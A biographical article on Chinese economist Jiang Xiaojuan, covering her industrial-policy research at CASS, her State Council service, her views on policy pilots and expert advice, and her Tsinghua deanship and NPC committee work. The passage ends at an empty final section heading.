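# Jiang Xiaojuan: economist, State Council official and Tsinghua dean

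## Training and research at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, to 2004

Jiang Xiaojuan (江小涓) is a Chinese economist who spent eighteen years at a state research academy and fourteen in central government before becoming a university dean. Her field is industrial economics, the study of how industries grow, how firms compete in them and how government intervention affects them.

The State Council is China's central government, or cabinet, headed by the premier. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) is a state research academy that also trains graduate students. The National People's Congress (NPC), the legislature, meets in full only once a year, and its Standing Committee legislates between sessions.

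The dates below come mainly from *Jiang Xiaojuan*, an entry in China Vitae, an online directory of Chinese officials. Her most recent positions come from *Jiang Xiaojuan warns against overemphasizing import substitution*, an issue of Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese policy.

- 1984–1986: teacher in Xi'an
- 1986–1989: doctoral student at CASS
- 1989–2004: researcher at CASS, in industrial economics and then in finance and trade economics
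- 2004–2011: deputy director of the Research Office of the State Council, the cabinet's policy-research and drafting office
- 2011–2018: deputy secretary-general of the State Council
- 2012–2017: alternate member of the Communist Party's Central Committee
- From 2018: dean of Tsinghua University's School of Public Policy and Management, and in the same period a member of the NPC Standing Committee
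- More recently: president of the Chinese Society of Industrial Economics and professor at the University of CASS

### Training and posts

Jiang's first profession was nursing. Pekingnology's *Former Deputy Secretary-General of State Council on foreign investment, WTO, industrial policy*, dated 27 June 2021, translates parts of her academic autobiography into English. She recalls entering a health school in Xi'an in 1972, working in a city hospital from the end of 1973, and spending most of a year from 1977 with a travelling medical team in Zhenping, a poor county in the far south of Shaanxi. In one family there, all five children had tuberculosis and only the two boys got medicine. Decades later, when people told Jiang that free care had reached everyone during the Cultural Revolution, she thought of these cases.

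Biographies give Jiang's birth year as either 1956 or 1957; China Vitae has 1957. They list Xi'an Jiaotong University as the place where Jiang studied economics, but Jiang (2021), in *What Electric Fans Tell Us About China's Industrial Policy*, describes being a graduate student at the Shaanxi Institute of Finance and Economics, which has since become part of that university. China Vitae gives 1981 as the year of graduation but also lists Jiang as a student from 1981 to 1984. Both could be right if Jiang finished a first degree in 1981 and then began graduate study, but that is a guess. Jiang then taught in Xi'an for two years, began a doctorate at CASS in 1986, and was a visiting scholar at Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand from November 1987 to January 1989.

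At CASS Jiang joined the industrial development division of the Institute of Industrial Economics. Zhu Rongji, premier from 1998, had once run the division, and Jiang inherited his desk with a bundle of his manuscripts in a drawer. Zhu, then mayor of Shanghai, sent word that nobody needed to keep them, so Jiang threw them out as waste paper. Two years later she was running the division herself. When they met in 1998, Zhu joked that she was the person "who took my position, sat at my desk, and sold my manuscript".

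Sources disagree about Jiang's later post. China Vitae lists her as both director and deputy director of the Institute of Finance and Trade Economics, and dates several posts to 1989–2004 that she can't have held all at once. The institutional biography from ZGCTA lists her as director and Party secretary. She was probably director by the end of the period, and an earlier spell as deputy would explain the discrepancy. She had moved to the institute by 2002, since *Promoting Competition and Maintaining Monopoly* (Jiang 2002) lists her as a professor there.

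### Why governments pick badly

Jiang took up industrial policy (government measures that favour or restrain particular industries) when it was a fashionable subject. *The Rise of Industrial Policy in China, 1978-2012* (Heilmann and Shih, 2013) traces how exchanges with Japan shaped Chinese thinking about it. In March 1989 the State Council issued its first general industrial-policy document, with Japan's example in mind.

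Jiang's 1993 paper in *Economic Research Journal* (经济研究) examined China's industrial policy using public choice, the branch of economics that assumes officials and agencies have interests of their own, as buyers and sellers do. The argument is easiest to follow in a shorter piece from October of that year, *决策中的科学性、民主性问题和市场经济体制*, on science, democracy and the market in decision-making. People had complained for over a decade that government decisions went wrong because they weren't scientific or democratic enough, and Jiang asked why the complaint never led to better decisions.

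Her main example is the electric fan. In the early 1980s, as factories rushed into the business, officials convened well-known experts in production, markets and management. After much research, the experts advised holding national capacity at about 10 million fans a year and concentrating production in a few designated firms. By the late 1980s output and sales had reached about 50 million, including 10 million exported. The industry did consolidate around a few strong brands, but this happened through competition and produced a different layout from the one the experts had planned. Forecasters also underestimated industry as a whole, putting feasible growth for the 1980s at 7–8% or less.

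On this account, more research doesn't necessarily help, because some of what matters is how people will react to future events. Research can even widen disagreement. Scholars debating how to select "leading industries" proposed two criteria, then four, then eight, and both sides of the Three Gorges dam debate had properly conducted expert studies.

More consultation runs into a different problem, which public choice theory helps explain. Nearly every manufacturing ministry asked the central government to keep newcomers out of its own industries while encouraging its own firms to enter other ministries' industries. Jiang thinks this is rational. A ministry whose firms are failing faces complaints, demands for aid and perhaps criticism from above, and lobbying for protection is much easier than finding those firms new customers. The protection harms would-be entrants and consumers. Consulting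 all the ministries therefore produces a longer list of competing claims, and no amount of expertise can settle which should win.

Jiang's remedy was to move most decisions to firms and individuals, who need to know only their own circumstances and the prices they face, a point about prices she credited to Friedrich Hayek. She kept a role for experts where knowledge is the main constraint, as with energy prospects or the environment, and for government in public goods such as infrastructure. This is a good argument against one kind of policy, but there is little evidence for how widely it applies. Jiang picked the fan forecast because it failed. The article includes no count of official forecasts that proved right, and the claim that central decisions cause more trouble than they cure is based on reasoning rather than measurement.

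### Refrigerators, cotton and loss-making state firms

In her later work on particular industries, Jiang counted more than eighty comprehensive industrial policies issued by the central government between 1978 and 1997, excluding those of individual ministries, and sorted them by their effect on competition. The policies mostly encouraged competition until the mid-1980s, then mostly restrained it for the next decade because new non-state firms were taking customers from state ones. After that they did both, opening up monopolies such as telecommunications while shutting small producers in coal, steel, cement, oil refining and glass.

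The refrigerator industry illustrates the first two phases. The government gave makers of consumer goods priority in energy, materials and foreign exchange, and pressed heavy-industry and defence plants to switch to consumer products. Many firms entered the industry.

| Year | Refrigerators made in China | Share of the four largest makers |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 101,000 | 74.5% |
| 1985 | 1.45 million | 39.4% |
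| 1988 | 7.58 million | 29.0% |

In June 1985 the State Council tried to stop the rush by approving a plan to cut the number of factories from 116 to 41, bar new ones for about two years and require production permits. The plan held for a year or two. But demand was soaring and profits were high, so local governments and firms found ways around the rules, and another 180 factories appeared in 1987 and 1988. Jiang argues that firms cooperate with policies that help them and evade those that hurt them, which makes support far more effective than restriction. The figures fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that booming demand would have drawn firms in even without the early support. Evidence from a single industry can't distinguish between them.

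Cotton textiles fared much worse. Jiang's 1998 study in *Economic Research Journal* treats the industry as a case of inefficient competition during the move to a market economy, and the 2002 article outlines the main steps. In the mid-1970s China had about 180 medium-sized and large state cotton mills, which did not compete because the plan fixed their output, prices and wages. Early reform let mills sell above-quota output at prices within 15% of the state price. From the mid-1980s, the government steered cheap cotton to the large urban mills to force smaller, mainly private ones to close. By the mid-1990s almost all state textile firms were losing money.

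A market with many firms can still fail to sort good firms from bad if the state allocates the main raw material by size and ownership. A small mill with low costs can then go under while a large one with high costs survives.

Other economists worried about crowding in general. In *我国产业过度竞争的类型及其治理*, an article on types of "excessive competition", Gao (1997) partly blamed local governments that lured firms with tax breaks, loans and land, and counted refrigerators among the industries that suffered. Jiang considered the refrigerator industry a success. The disagreement is partly about timing, since idle factories look like pure waste until weaker firms have left the industry and the survivors are selling more at lower prices.

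Jiang also co-led a joint CASS project on state firms' losses. The team divided the causes into institutional and non-institutional ones. The institutional causes inside the firm were faulty internal arrangements and backward management. The external ones were that state firms had carried most of the cost of more than ten years of reform and had been through booms and slumps made worse by poor macroeconomic management, as well as abrupt changes in taxes, accounting rules and the exchange rate. State firms tended to blame non-state competitors, but the team's findings implied that closing small private mines and mills would solve only a small part of the problem.

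In 1998 the study won the team a Sun Yefang prize, one of the most prestigious in Chinese economics. In a later round, 29 senior economists chose the winners from a shortlist drawn from more than 200 applications, according to the University of Maryland's *Award is One of China's Highest Honors in Economics*. ZGCTA credits Jiang with four Sun Yefang awards in all.

In 2012, after leaving CASS, Jiang received a second joint honour, the China Economic Theory Innovation Award. She shared it with Ma Jiantang, then head of the national statistics bureau, and Zhou Shulian, a CASS industrial economist. The award dates from 2008 and carries 1 million yuan, according to Peking University HSBC Business School's *PHBS Professor wins 7th China Economic Theory Innovation Award* (2015). A large panel decides it by ballot. The round before Jiang's had 202 voters, according to Peking University's *Prof.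 Zhang Weiying awarded for economic theory innovation* (2011).

The winning theory concerns structural adjustment, or how to correct an economy that has too much of some industries and too little of others. It proposes using markets and administrative measures together to remove institutional barriers, connect divided markets for labour and capital, relieve bottlenecks and select leading industries. The last aim is an odd one for Jiang, who in 1993 had made fun of the ever-growing list of criteria for selecting such industries. The theory has three authors, and their individual contributions can't be determined from the prize.

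### Foreign investment and WTO entry

The same question about newcomers and incumbents was far more sensitive when the newcomers were foreign. In *外商直接投资对我国产业结构变动和产业政策效果的影响*, an early-1990s article on how foreign direct investment affects industrial structure, Jiang notes that foreign-invested firms' share of China's exports rose from 16.8% to 20.4% in 1992. By the end of the decade, many people thought foreign capital was stifling domestic industry.

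Around 1998 a retired official of ministerial rank wrote to the State Council that the best Chinese detergent makers had all gone into joint ventures and that foreigners had taken over the industry. Jiang had just written an internal report that drew the opposite conclusion from much the same facts, and Zhu Rongji called her in to explain it. She argued that most jobs had survived, wages and output had risen, and plants that used to pollute heavily had become much cleaner. The Chinese side held a smaller share, but of businesses that were worth more. She conceded that familiar brands might disappear, and suggested encouraging the joint ventures to keep them or create new ones.

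A year later, critics came to a lecture to ask why Jiang defended foreign firms that paid Chinese workers a fraction of wages abroad. The press had reported that a joint venture earned about $1.40 for stitching a football, against $4 in Eastern Europe. Jiang had visited a sports-goods joint venture in northern Jiangsu, where workers made over 500 yuan a month. Nearby farmers had incomes below 1,000 yuan a year, and the average wage in township enterprises was under 5,000. The workers were fed up with visitors who denounced their employer but had no better job to offer. These facts are a strong answer to the claim that the jobs harmed the workers, but they don't address the other half of the complaint, which was how the brand and the factory divided the profit. Jiang later read the critics' articles, found some of their points reasonable, and wrote her own piece on foreign firms that took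 the best customers and left state firms with the duty to serve everyone.

Many people feared that joining the World Trade Organization (WTO), as China did in 2001, would destroy industries that were barely surviving behind tariffs of 60–100%. Jiang replied that hardly anyone paid those tariffs. In the car industry, foreign-invested firms and firms in development zones brought in more than 80% of imported core components, and with their exemptions they paid under 15%. A new rate of 15–20% would change little for them. The argument works well for components but is weaker for finished cars, because Chinese makers would still face cheaper imports. There, Jiang was relying on domestic firms' ability to adapt.

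Jiang remembers being almost the only Chinese scholar to say plainly that industry would not suffer a major shock, and says that leaders repeatedly wrote comments on her reports. She gave this account long after the outcome was known, but the forecast did hold up well. Her support for entry had limits. In the 2002 article, she warned that multinationals might build monopolies in China and called for faster work on competition law. She also hoped that outside commitments would force reforms at home. The East is Read's *Jiang Xiaojuan* reports that in recent speeches she has stressed the reverse, that opening-up depends on domestic reform.

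Her fullest treatment of foreign firms is a 2002 book on what they contributed to growth, industrial upgrading and competitiveness. She also wrote a journal paper on how they compete. To find out whether multinationals brought good technology or dumped old equipment, Jiang surveyed 127 firms in China with multinational investment. She found that 76% used technology that was the most advanced or fairly advanced by their parent companies' standards, and 65% had brought in technology that China had lacked.

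Jiang had the book with her in early 2003 at a science ministry conference on major national technology projects. Many speakers said that foreign investors transferred only backward technology and that market-driven firms couldn't think long term, so the state had to organise the research. Jiang read out the survey results, which got a cool reception, and argued further the next day. She accepted state projects where markets can't or won't act, on the model of the nuclear and satellite programmes. But many of the proposed technologies would have to compete with foreign rivals for sales, which takes more than a laboratory breakthrough. A producer also needs low costs, few defects, good timing and suppliers, and Jiang thought entrepreneurs risking their own money were more likely to get all of these right. In her autobiography she adds the examples of Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, none of which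 the state chose.

The survey undercuts the charge of dumping, but it measures the technology inside foreign-invested firms, and the experts in the room cared at least as much about how much of that technology Chinese firms could learn. Later work supports part of Jiang's view. *市场竞争与外商直接投资技术转移* (2005), a study of Chinese manufacturing that cites Jiang's journal paper, finds that foreign firms bring in more technology when they face stronger competition. It adds that the competition has to come from domestic firms of some size and strength, rather than from many tiny ones.

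In 2003 and 2004 Jiang went to eight European countries with a trade ministry team to argue for recognizing China as a market economy, a status it had been denied under the WTO terms. In the second half of 2003 she helped draft the documents for a plenary session of the Party's Central Committee. She proposed a line giving all firms, whatever their ownership, equal access to inputs, equal terms of competition and equal legal protection. Jiang says the idea appeared in several parts of the text. In 2004 she left CASS for the State Council's Research Office.

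## Inside the State Council, 2004 to 2018

In *How Academic Research Contributes to China's Decision-Making*, a translated part of her *Academic Autobiography*, Jiang recalls asking an old leader of CASS how to do well at the State Council's Research Office. He told her not to treat the job as a stage for her theoretical knowledge, but to put her own ideas away and look, listen and learn. He had noticed that she looked hesitant, according to this translation, or smug, according to a second one, Jiang's *Academic Reflections on Government Work*.

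### From drafting to coordination

The Research Office drafts major government documents, including the premier's annual report to the NPC. Jiang had already worked on the Party's plenary documents in 2003. She spent seven years as a deputy director of the office. According to China Vitae, from 2009 she was also deputy secretary of its leading Party group, the small committee through which the Party directs a government body. Official documents rarely name their drafters, so it is hard to tell what she wrote there, but she mentions drafting one around 2004 that had a part on social security.

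In 2011 Jiang became a deputy secretary-general of the State Council, a post that usually carries the rank of vice-minister. Guo Wei, for example, took the same route in July 2021, when the State Council moved him from deputy director of the Research Office to deputy secretary-general.

Under the State Council's (2013) work rules, each vice-premier or state councillor (a rank just below) is in charge of an assigned set of subjects. The secretary-general handles daily business under the premier. The deputy secretaries-general help with this, and several each act as chief of staff to a particular vice-premier. Most large reforms involve several ministries with their own budgets and views, so much of the work is getting those ministries to act together.

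Jiang worked for Liu Yandong. Liu was a state councillor in 2009, when she met Hong Kong's education secretary (Hong Kong government, 2009), and became a vice-premier only in March 2013, nearly two years after Jiang became deputy secretary-general. Jiang links her time in that post with education, science and technology, and health care, and Liu's public engagements cover the same fields. In the summer of 2014, Liu toured hospitals and medical colleges in the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang and called for deeper health reform and more science and technology services, according to the National Health Commission's *Vice-premier Liu Yandong urges deepening healthcare reform* (2014). The State Council's *Vice-premier urges building world-class universities* (2018) describes her visits to a university, vocational colleges, a hospital of traditional Chinese medicine and a community clinic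 in Chongqing.

Jiang was also an alternate member of the Party's 18th Central Committee, from 2012 to 2017. The committee is made up of senior officials and formally leads the Party between its five-yearly congresses. Alternates attend its plenary sessions but can't vote. Membership reflected Jiang's standing in the Party and wasn't a separate job.

The best outside evidence of Jiang's part in a particular reform concerns health. In October 2016 the State Council (2016) changed the membership of its leading group on medical reform, a committee of the main ministries involved. Liu headed it. Four of the five deputy heads ran the health commission, the national planning agency, the finance ministry and the ministry then in charge of social insurance. Jiang was the fifth, and the only one without a ministry of her own, which fits her role as a coordinator. She therefore belonged to the group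 in which the main ministries bargained over health reform. What she argued for there is unknown, and a membership list is not enough evidence to credit her with any measure.

Jiang was still accompanying Liu on 2 March 2018, when Liu visited the maternity and children's departments of a Beijing hospital. Wu, in *Vice Premier LIU Yandong Visits Peking University First Hospital*, and Zhong, a writer for Peking University's news site, both list Jiang among the officials present. By that summer, other officials had taken over health work. On 14 June the State Council (2018) named a new vice-premier, Sun Chunlan, as head of its AIDS committee and another deputy secretary-general, Ding Xiangyang, as one of Sun's deputies. A month later, Ding also held the deputy secretary-general's seat on the medical reform group, according to *Work group on medical reform revamped* (State Council, 2018). These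 changes are consistent with lists of officeholders, which date Jiang's term from 15 June 2011 to 22 June 2018.

### Who decides when arguments run out

Jiang says little about any of this in her autobiography. She explains that administrative work isn't the book's focus and that she isn't sure what she can talk about. She writes instead about how research and government decisions affect each other, often leaving out names and dates. The book is therefore good evidence of how a senior official understood policymaking, but not of what she changed. She doesn't claim credit for any particular policy in her account of these years.

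She starts from the premise that few important decisions have everyone's support. People can discuss their reasons with one another, but argument rarely changes their positions. When positions conflict, the top leaders have to listen to everyone and then choose.

Her main example is pollution. The public wanted tougher oversight, and hardly anyone defended the damage. But once the government proposed to act, people raised objections about economic growth, extra investment and taking on too much international responsibility. Scholars couldn't settle the dispute because they started from different premises. They even disagreed about which policy was fairer to the poor. One side held that strict rules favour the rich, who care about quality of life, while the poor need income first. The other side replied that the rich can drink bottled water, eat imported food or move abroad, while the poor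 have to live with the pollution. On Jiang's account, the two sides never agreed. Strict measures came when the top leadership decided to act, under Xi Jinping's slogan that "lucid waters and lush mountains are invaluable assets".

She tells a similar story about the campaign to cut official approvals. Most officials with approval powers believed that those powers existed for good reason and that giving them up would create new problems. The top leaders thought that the government controlled too much, managed it badly and was weakening firms' motivation. They pushed the reform through, and Jiang says the situation changed significantly.

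These officials behave much like the ministries in Jiang's 1993 article, each of which had a sound case for keeping its powers. Her remedy then was to leave most decisions to firms and individuals, but now she relies on leaders strong enough to overrule the ministries. For approvals, the two remedies are compatible, because the leaders were ordering officials to decide less. For pollution, state action has a standard justification, because a factory doesn't bear all the harm its smoke causes.

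But leaders can also overrule a ministry that is right. Jiang gives no example of this, and she had good reason not to, since she was a sitting member of the NPC Standing Committee when the translations appeared. Her two cases show that a decision from the top can end a deadlock, but not how often such decisions are good.

### Pilots and the problem of scale

Many Chinese reforms begin with a pilot, a trial in a few places before a decision on adopting the policy nationwide. Jiang gives five purposes that a pilot can serve:

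- to find out how an untried policy works and improve it, which is what most pilots are for
- to make a compromise with opponents easier, since a small trial leaves room to retreat
- to let places start when they are ready, as when willing provinces and cities went first in reforming the college entrance exam
- to stall, when a department under pressure to reform starts a pilot to relieve the pressure and then waits to see what happens
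- to attract favours, when a pilot brings special privileges or political credit and regions court the department that hands it out

Jiang declines to give examples of stalling or favour-seeking. She says both are very rare and hopes favour-seeking won't become a trend. An official in her position would have seen many pilots, which gives her claim some weight, but she offers no figures.

The purposes also conflict, since a politically useful pilot can be a bad experiment. If well-prepared provinces volunteer first, or a pilot comes with special privileges, good results may be due to those advantages rather than the policy.

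Jiang argues that even a good experiment can be misleading. A small local pilot hires too few people and buys too little to affect prices in the wider market. A national policy raises demand everywhere at once, which changes prices and wages, so its results differ from those of the pilot.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a subsidy makes hospitals want 5% more nurses at current pay. In a single pilot city, hospitals can hire nearly all of them, partly by recruiting from elsewhere, and national pay hardly changes. If every city gets the subsidy, hospitals can't all fill their posts by recruiting from each other, so they bid up pay. If each 1% rise in pay brings 0.5% more people into nursing and makes hospitals want 0.5% fewer nurses, pay has to rise by about 5% before supply meets demand, and hospitals end up employing only about 2.5% more nurses. That is about half the increase seen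 in the pilot, and hospitals also pay the higher wage to the nurses they already had.

The size of the effect depends on how easily supply can grow. If higher pay brought in new nurses ten times as readily, the national increase would be about 4.5%, close to the pilot's result. Some policies, such as shortening a form, use hardly any scarce labour or materials. Others work better at scale, as a shared system of medical records would if patients often changed hospitals. The argument is therefore a reason to ask, before a rollout, which prices the policy would change, not a reason to distrust pilots in general.

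Jiang's own example is the public–private partnership, in which a company finances or runs a public project. A few pilot projects can get careful management and plenty of official attention, but hundreds can't, and the risk of corruption grows. The scarce resource here is good supervision, which more money won't quickly produce.

Jiang expected to find a lot of research on the difference between pilots and full-scale policies, but found hardly any. Economists have long studied the general problem as "general-equilibrium effects", but her complaint is about the pilots that Chinese governments run.

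### Advice that leaders can use

Jiang has the same complaint about academic advice in general. As deputy secretary-general, she got ideas from many studies of education, science and health care, but she found that on the whole they had too much reasoning and too little calculation. She thinks this made officials less willing to accept them.

Her favourite counterexample is a paper by the economist Lawrence Lau (刘遵义), published around 2004 in the journal *Comparative Studies* (比较). Lau worked out in detail how different plans for social security reform would be financed and whether they could be sustained. Jiang was then drafting her document, which had a part on social security, and she showed the paper to a leader, who wished there were more studies like it. The leader said everyone knew that China should build a social security system, but it would be irresponsible to start without clear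 accounts.

This is the closest Jiang comes to describing her own part in a decision. She took a piece of research to someone with power, who liked it, but she doesn't say whether the document changed as a result.

Her request for more calculation seems inconsistent with her early work, since the experts who got electric fans so wrong had also done plenty of research. But fan sales depended on the decisions of millions of buyers and thousands of firms, while the cost of a pension scheme depends more on people's ages and on rules the government sets. Pension forecasts still go wrong because wages and retirement habits change, but a government that promises pensions has to make some estimate of the cost.

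Scholars can also have influence when many of them agree. In 1999, a group drafting the Party's decision on reforming state-owned enterprises received hundreds of reports and suggestions from research institutions and individual scholars. The vast majority of these contributors wanted substantial progress, and wanted state firms to stop competing with other firms in ordinary industries. Jiang says this agreement had an important effect on the decision. It may have, but Zhu Rongji's government was already overhauling state firms, and scholars may have been more willing to recommend a course that leaders seemed to favour. One can't tell how much the reports mattered without knowing what the drafters intended before receiving them.

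A single expert can matter when officials are unsure how to judge a problem. In one case Jiang describes, a form of academic misconduct had become a major issue among Chinese scholars and was causing bad publicity abroad. The departments responsible couldn't tell how serious it was and showed signs of letting it go. Xue Lan, the Tsinghua professor whom Jiang later succeeded as dean, analysed the problem in depth, argued for dealing with it seriously and suggested how. Jiang says this helped to move the work forward. This case is more convincing than the 1999 one because the officials were leaning towards inaction before Xue stepped in. But Jiang doesn't give the date, the type of misconduct or the government's eventual response, so outsiders can't check her account.

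Economists also get a hearing when they question welfare promises that the country can't afford. Doing so has become less comfortable since the internet gave the public more ways to respond. During the health care reform, experts who opposed setting basic coverage and reimbursement rates too high were criticized for lacking compassion. Experts have grown more cautious as a result. Jiang remembers several who had clear opinions on an important issue but in public said only that the country needed both A and B. When she asked whether they meant to give both equal weight or to stress one, they thought about it and chose the Chinese phrasing that stresses B.

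Jiang is less sympathetic to scholars who propose sweeping reforms without working out the costs or likely problems. She has in mind critics who say that company bailouts during the 2008 financial crisis preserved weak firms and surplus capacity and led to problems later. (One translation gives the date as 2018, apparently in error, while the other gives 2008.)

Jiang concedes that everyone could see problems coming. But each government wanted other countries' firms to fail first, and companies and banks owed each other so much that one failure could have caused others. Few critics, then or later, produced a complete and costed plan that would have avoided the worst outcome. This is a fair defence of acting quickly in a panic, but a weaker one of the size of the bailouts or how long the support lasted, which probably caused much of the surplus capacity. Jiang was a deputy director of the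 Research Office at the time, so she was defending a government in which she had served.

### Good policies kept too long

Jiang is unusually tentative about the larger question behind the bailouts, which is when government should intervene at all. She credits China's forty years of prosperity to markets and openness, but she also thinks a fast-growing economy is less stable than a mature one and needs more regulation. Local governments are able to interfere in business, and they have a reason to because they compete with each other on growth.

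Some of that interference helped. Jiang says Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu all received a lot of support from local governments in their early years. Elsewhere in the autobiography, she uses the same three companies as examples of success that the state didn't plan. Both can be true, since a city can help a firm that no ministry has picked, but the local support makes the companies poor examples of what entrepreneurs achieve on their own.

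Foreign investors also got special care from local governments for years and, as Jiang recalls, never complained that this broke market rules. When China began to stress equal treatment for domestic and foreign firms, some said the investment environment was getting worse. Jiang suspects that they now had to follow procedures for things they used to settle by "going to the mayor". This is only her impression, whereas her earlier defence of foreign investment drew on a survey. She accepts that the environment still needs to improve.

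She concludes that the "bad" policies people criticise are often "good" policies that have run for too long. The principle that intervention should be reasonable is sensible, but it may be unclear where the line falls in a particular case. A practical remedy, which she doesn't discuss, would be to set an end date for supportive policies when they begin.

Jiang's other story about the role of government comes from 2009, when the Party's Organization Department, which manages officials' careers, sent a group of officials to study at Tsinghua and at Harvard's Kennedy School, with Jiang as head of the class. The course lasted two months according to one translation, and two months at each university according to the other. Crisis management was a major subject at Harvard, and the teacher began with several case studies. A Chinese city's Party secretary then came to the front and told the class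 that the American approach was too complicated and still missed many kinds of crisis. The secretary said that in China, the Party secretary finds the right people, tells them to deal with the crisis and mobilises whatever they need, using the written plan only as a baseline.

Other secretaries and mayors told their own stories, and the teacher called in the teaching assistant to listen. By Jiang's account, the teacher concluded that China has its own arrangements for handling crises and that some of them work quite well. The officials telling the stories had been in charge, however, and were unlikely to pick their failures. One of the secretaries later told Jiang proudly how useful the course had been. Back in China, the secretary had given a "very theoretical" talk on emergency management and been praised for reaching a "Harvard" level.

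This reminded Jiang of a remark by the economist Ronald Coase about his time as a civil servant. His boss never took his advice, but Coase kept giving it. He reckoned, correctly by Jiang's account, that the boss would remember the advice when people came for instructions and he needed something new to say.

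## Tsinghua, the National People's Congress and later posts

Most of the posts Jiang took after leaving the State Council were advisory. The main exceptions were her deanship at Tsinghua and a seat on the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress.

| Post | Dates | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Member, NPC Standing Committee | 13th NPC, 2018–2023 | Voting on laws |
| Vice-chair, NPC Social Construction Committee | 13th NPC, 2018–2023 | Preparing and examining bills |
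| Dean, Tsinghua School of Public Policy and Management | From November 2018; ended between September 2021 and August 2023 | Running the school |
| Director, Tsinghua's centre for science and technology development and governance | During the deanship | Running a research centre |
| President, Chinese Public Administration Society | From January 2019, probably until February 2023 | Leading a learned society |
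| Head of that society's academic advisory committee | After February 2023 | Advice |
| Professor, University of CASS (UCASS) | By December 2024 | Teaching and research |
| President, Chinese Society of Industrial Economics | Recent, starting date unclear | Leading a learned society |
| Director, national data expert advisory committee | By November 2026 | Advice |

### Dean at Tsinghua

Tsinghua installed Jiang as dean on 15 November 2018, in front of more than 200 professors and students. She replaced Xue Lan, dean since 2008, whose advice on academic misconduct she praises in her autobiography. According to Tsinghua University's *Professer Jiang XiaoJuan was appointed Dean of the School of Public Policy* (2018), the university's president, Qiu Yong, said she was chosen because she was a well-known scholar of industrial economics and the wider economy, had long held senior posts in the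 public sector, and knew from the inside how policy was made. He also said that she understood the school and would help it become one of the world's leading schools.

The point made at the ceremony about policymaking was specific to Jiang. Xue had taught in China for more than twenty years, while Jiang had spent the previous fourteen in central government, which is useful experience for running a school that trains officials.

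Her own aims were much vaguer. She promised to strengthen cohesion and build a world-class school of public administration that would serve national development, people's well-being and human progress. She named no new programme and set no target, so there is little to measure her deanship against.

The school's clearest addition in her first year was a global academic advisory board, founded around the start of November 2019. Vice-premier Sun Chunlan met its foreign members. Tsinghua University also hosted an international forum on the development and governance of science and technology that week.

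The school's board met on 24 September 2021, when Jiang was dean. Zhou Xiaochuan, a former governor of China's central bank, moderated the meeting. The minister of science and technology and the president of CASS attended, and eight members and guests joined online. Few public policy schools could bring together so many senior officials. Jiang's years in government may have helped, but Tsinghua attracts them anyway.

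In her report to the board, Jiang said that over the past year the school had returned to normal teaching after the disruption of the pandemic, and that its staff had won honours. Over the next decade, she wanted it to train people for local and global public governance, connect theories of modernization with China's practical problems, and support new technology while paying attention to the ethics. In the nearer term, she planned to keep changing the professional degrees and build up high-level think tanks, according to Tsinghua University.

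Several speakers urged the school to address digital technology. Xie Fuzhan, the president of CASS, said governments faced risks from weak digital skills and late or missing supervision, and needed people trained across disciplines. Danny Quah, dean of the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy in Singapore, thought traditional economics, political science and public management had fallen behind social change, and hoped the Tsinghua school would help them catch up. It is unclear how much digital governance the school taught while Jiang was dean.

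At the same meeting, Qiu listed new institutes for climate change, carbon neutrality and the international governance of AI, along with a school of public health. He presented them as the university's work and didn't attribute any of them to Jiang.

Jiang also directed Tsinghua's centre for science and technology development and governance, according to ZGCTA. The role suited her experience coordinating science policy in the State Council. It is unclear when she took it over.

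Jiang is no longer dean, though many web pages still call her that. One is the ZGCTA biography, which also lists her as a member of the NPC Standing Committee and president of the Chinese Public Administration Society, a combination possible only from January 2019 until 2023 at the latest. Zhu Xufeng was dean by 8 August 2023, when the school used that title for him in reposting his article *Initiatives can help realize 2030 Agenda* (Zhu, 2023). Tsinghua University's *Management Team* also names him as dean. Jiang reported to the advisory board as dean in September 2021, so the handover came in the 22 months or so between then and August 2023.

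Zhu was promoted internally. An older Tsinghua University profile, *ZHU Xufeng*, lists him as an associate dean of the school and deputy director of the science and technology centre. His more recent Tsinghua profile lists him as head of both, so he succeeded Jiang in both posts. He has written books on Chinese think tanks and on how experts take part in policymaking, the subject Jiang approached from the government's side in her autobiography.

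### In the legislature

Jiang took her seat in the 13th NPC before she became dean. China's constitution bars members of the NPC Standing Committee from holding administrative office, so she couldn't serve on it and remain in the State Council for long. The NPC elected the committee in March 2018, but lists of officeholders give June as the month she left the State Council. The later date is probably when the government formally removed her from the post, some time after others had taken over her work.

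A deanship raised no such problem. The Standing Committee normally meets for several days every two months, which leaves members time for another job. It passes and interprets laws and checks how the government carries them out. Jiang was one of about 175 voting members. Bills rarely fail at the final vote, so a member who wants to change one has to do it earlier, while the text is still being revised.

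That makes her vice-chairmanship of the Social Construction Committee the more interesting post. (Tsinghua's announcement of her deanship translates the name as the Social Development Affairs Committee.) The NPC created it in 2018 as one of its special committees, which draft some bills, examine others and follow up on how laws work in practice, but can't pass laws.

The China Development Forum, an annual conference in Beijing, published a biography of Jiang for its March 2019 meeting. It describes the work as making, revising, enforcing and supervising law on social insurance, sport, the protection of women's and children's rights, and other subjects. This could mean that Jiang personally took charge of these fields, or it could just describe the committee's work. The second reading is safer because the list is about as broad as the committee's remit and Jiang was a vice-chair.

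The committee led the drafting of the revised Law on the Protection of Minors, and its chair, He Yiting, presented the bill to the Standing Committee in October 2019. The Standing Committee passed it in October 2020 after three readings, and it took effect on 1 June 2021. The revision expanded the law from 72 articles to 132 and added chapters on online protection and government duties.

Some of the additions apply to schools and other organisations that work closely with children. They must report suspected abuse at once, check whether job applicants have a record of sexual assault, abuse or similar offences, and not hire those who do. Another addition requires online game companies to verify players' identities and keep minors out between ten at night and eight in the morning. This rule soon mattered less, because in August 2021 the regulator limited minors to one hour of play a day, and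 only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

Jiang was a vice-chair of the committee that wrote the bill and, as a Standing Committee member, had a vote on it. These roles do not show which clauses she wanted or how much of the law is her work.

In April 2020, Caixin's *China Must Get a Grip on Data Collection in Wake of Covid-19* (2020) identified Jiang by three roles, calling her a lawmaker in the headline and head of the Tsinghua school in the opening sentence, then mentioning her former State Council post. The subject was data science, which isn't among the fields the 2019 biography lists for her committee. Remarks like these are better read as the views of an experienced individual than as a sign of what the legislature planned.

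The 13th NPC's term ended in March 2023. Descriptions of Jiang from 2024 and 2026 don't mention a seat in the next one.

### Learned societies and advisory posts

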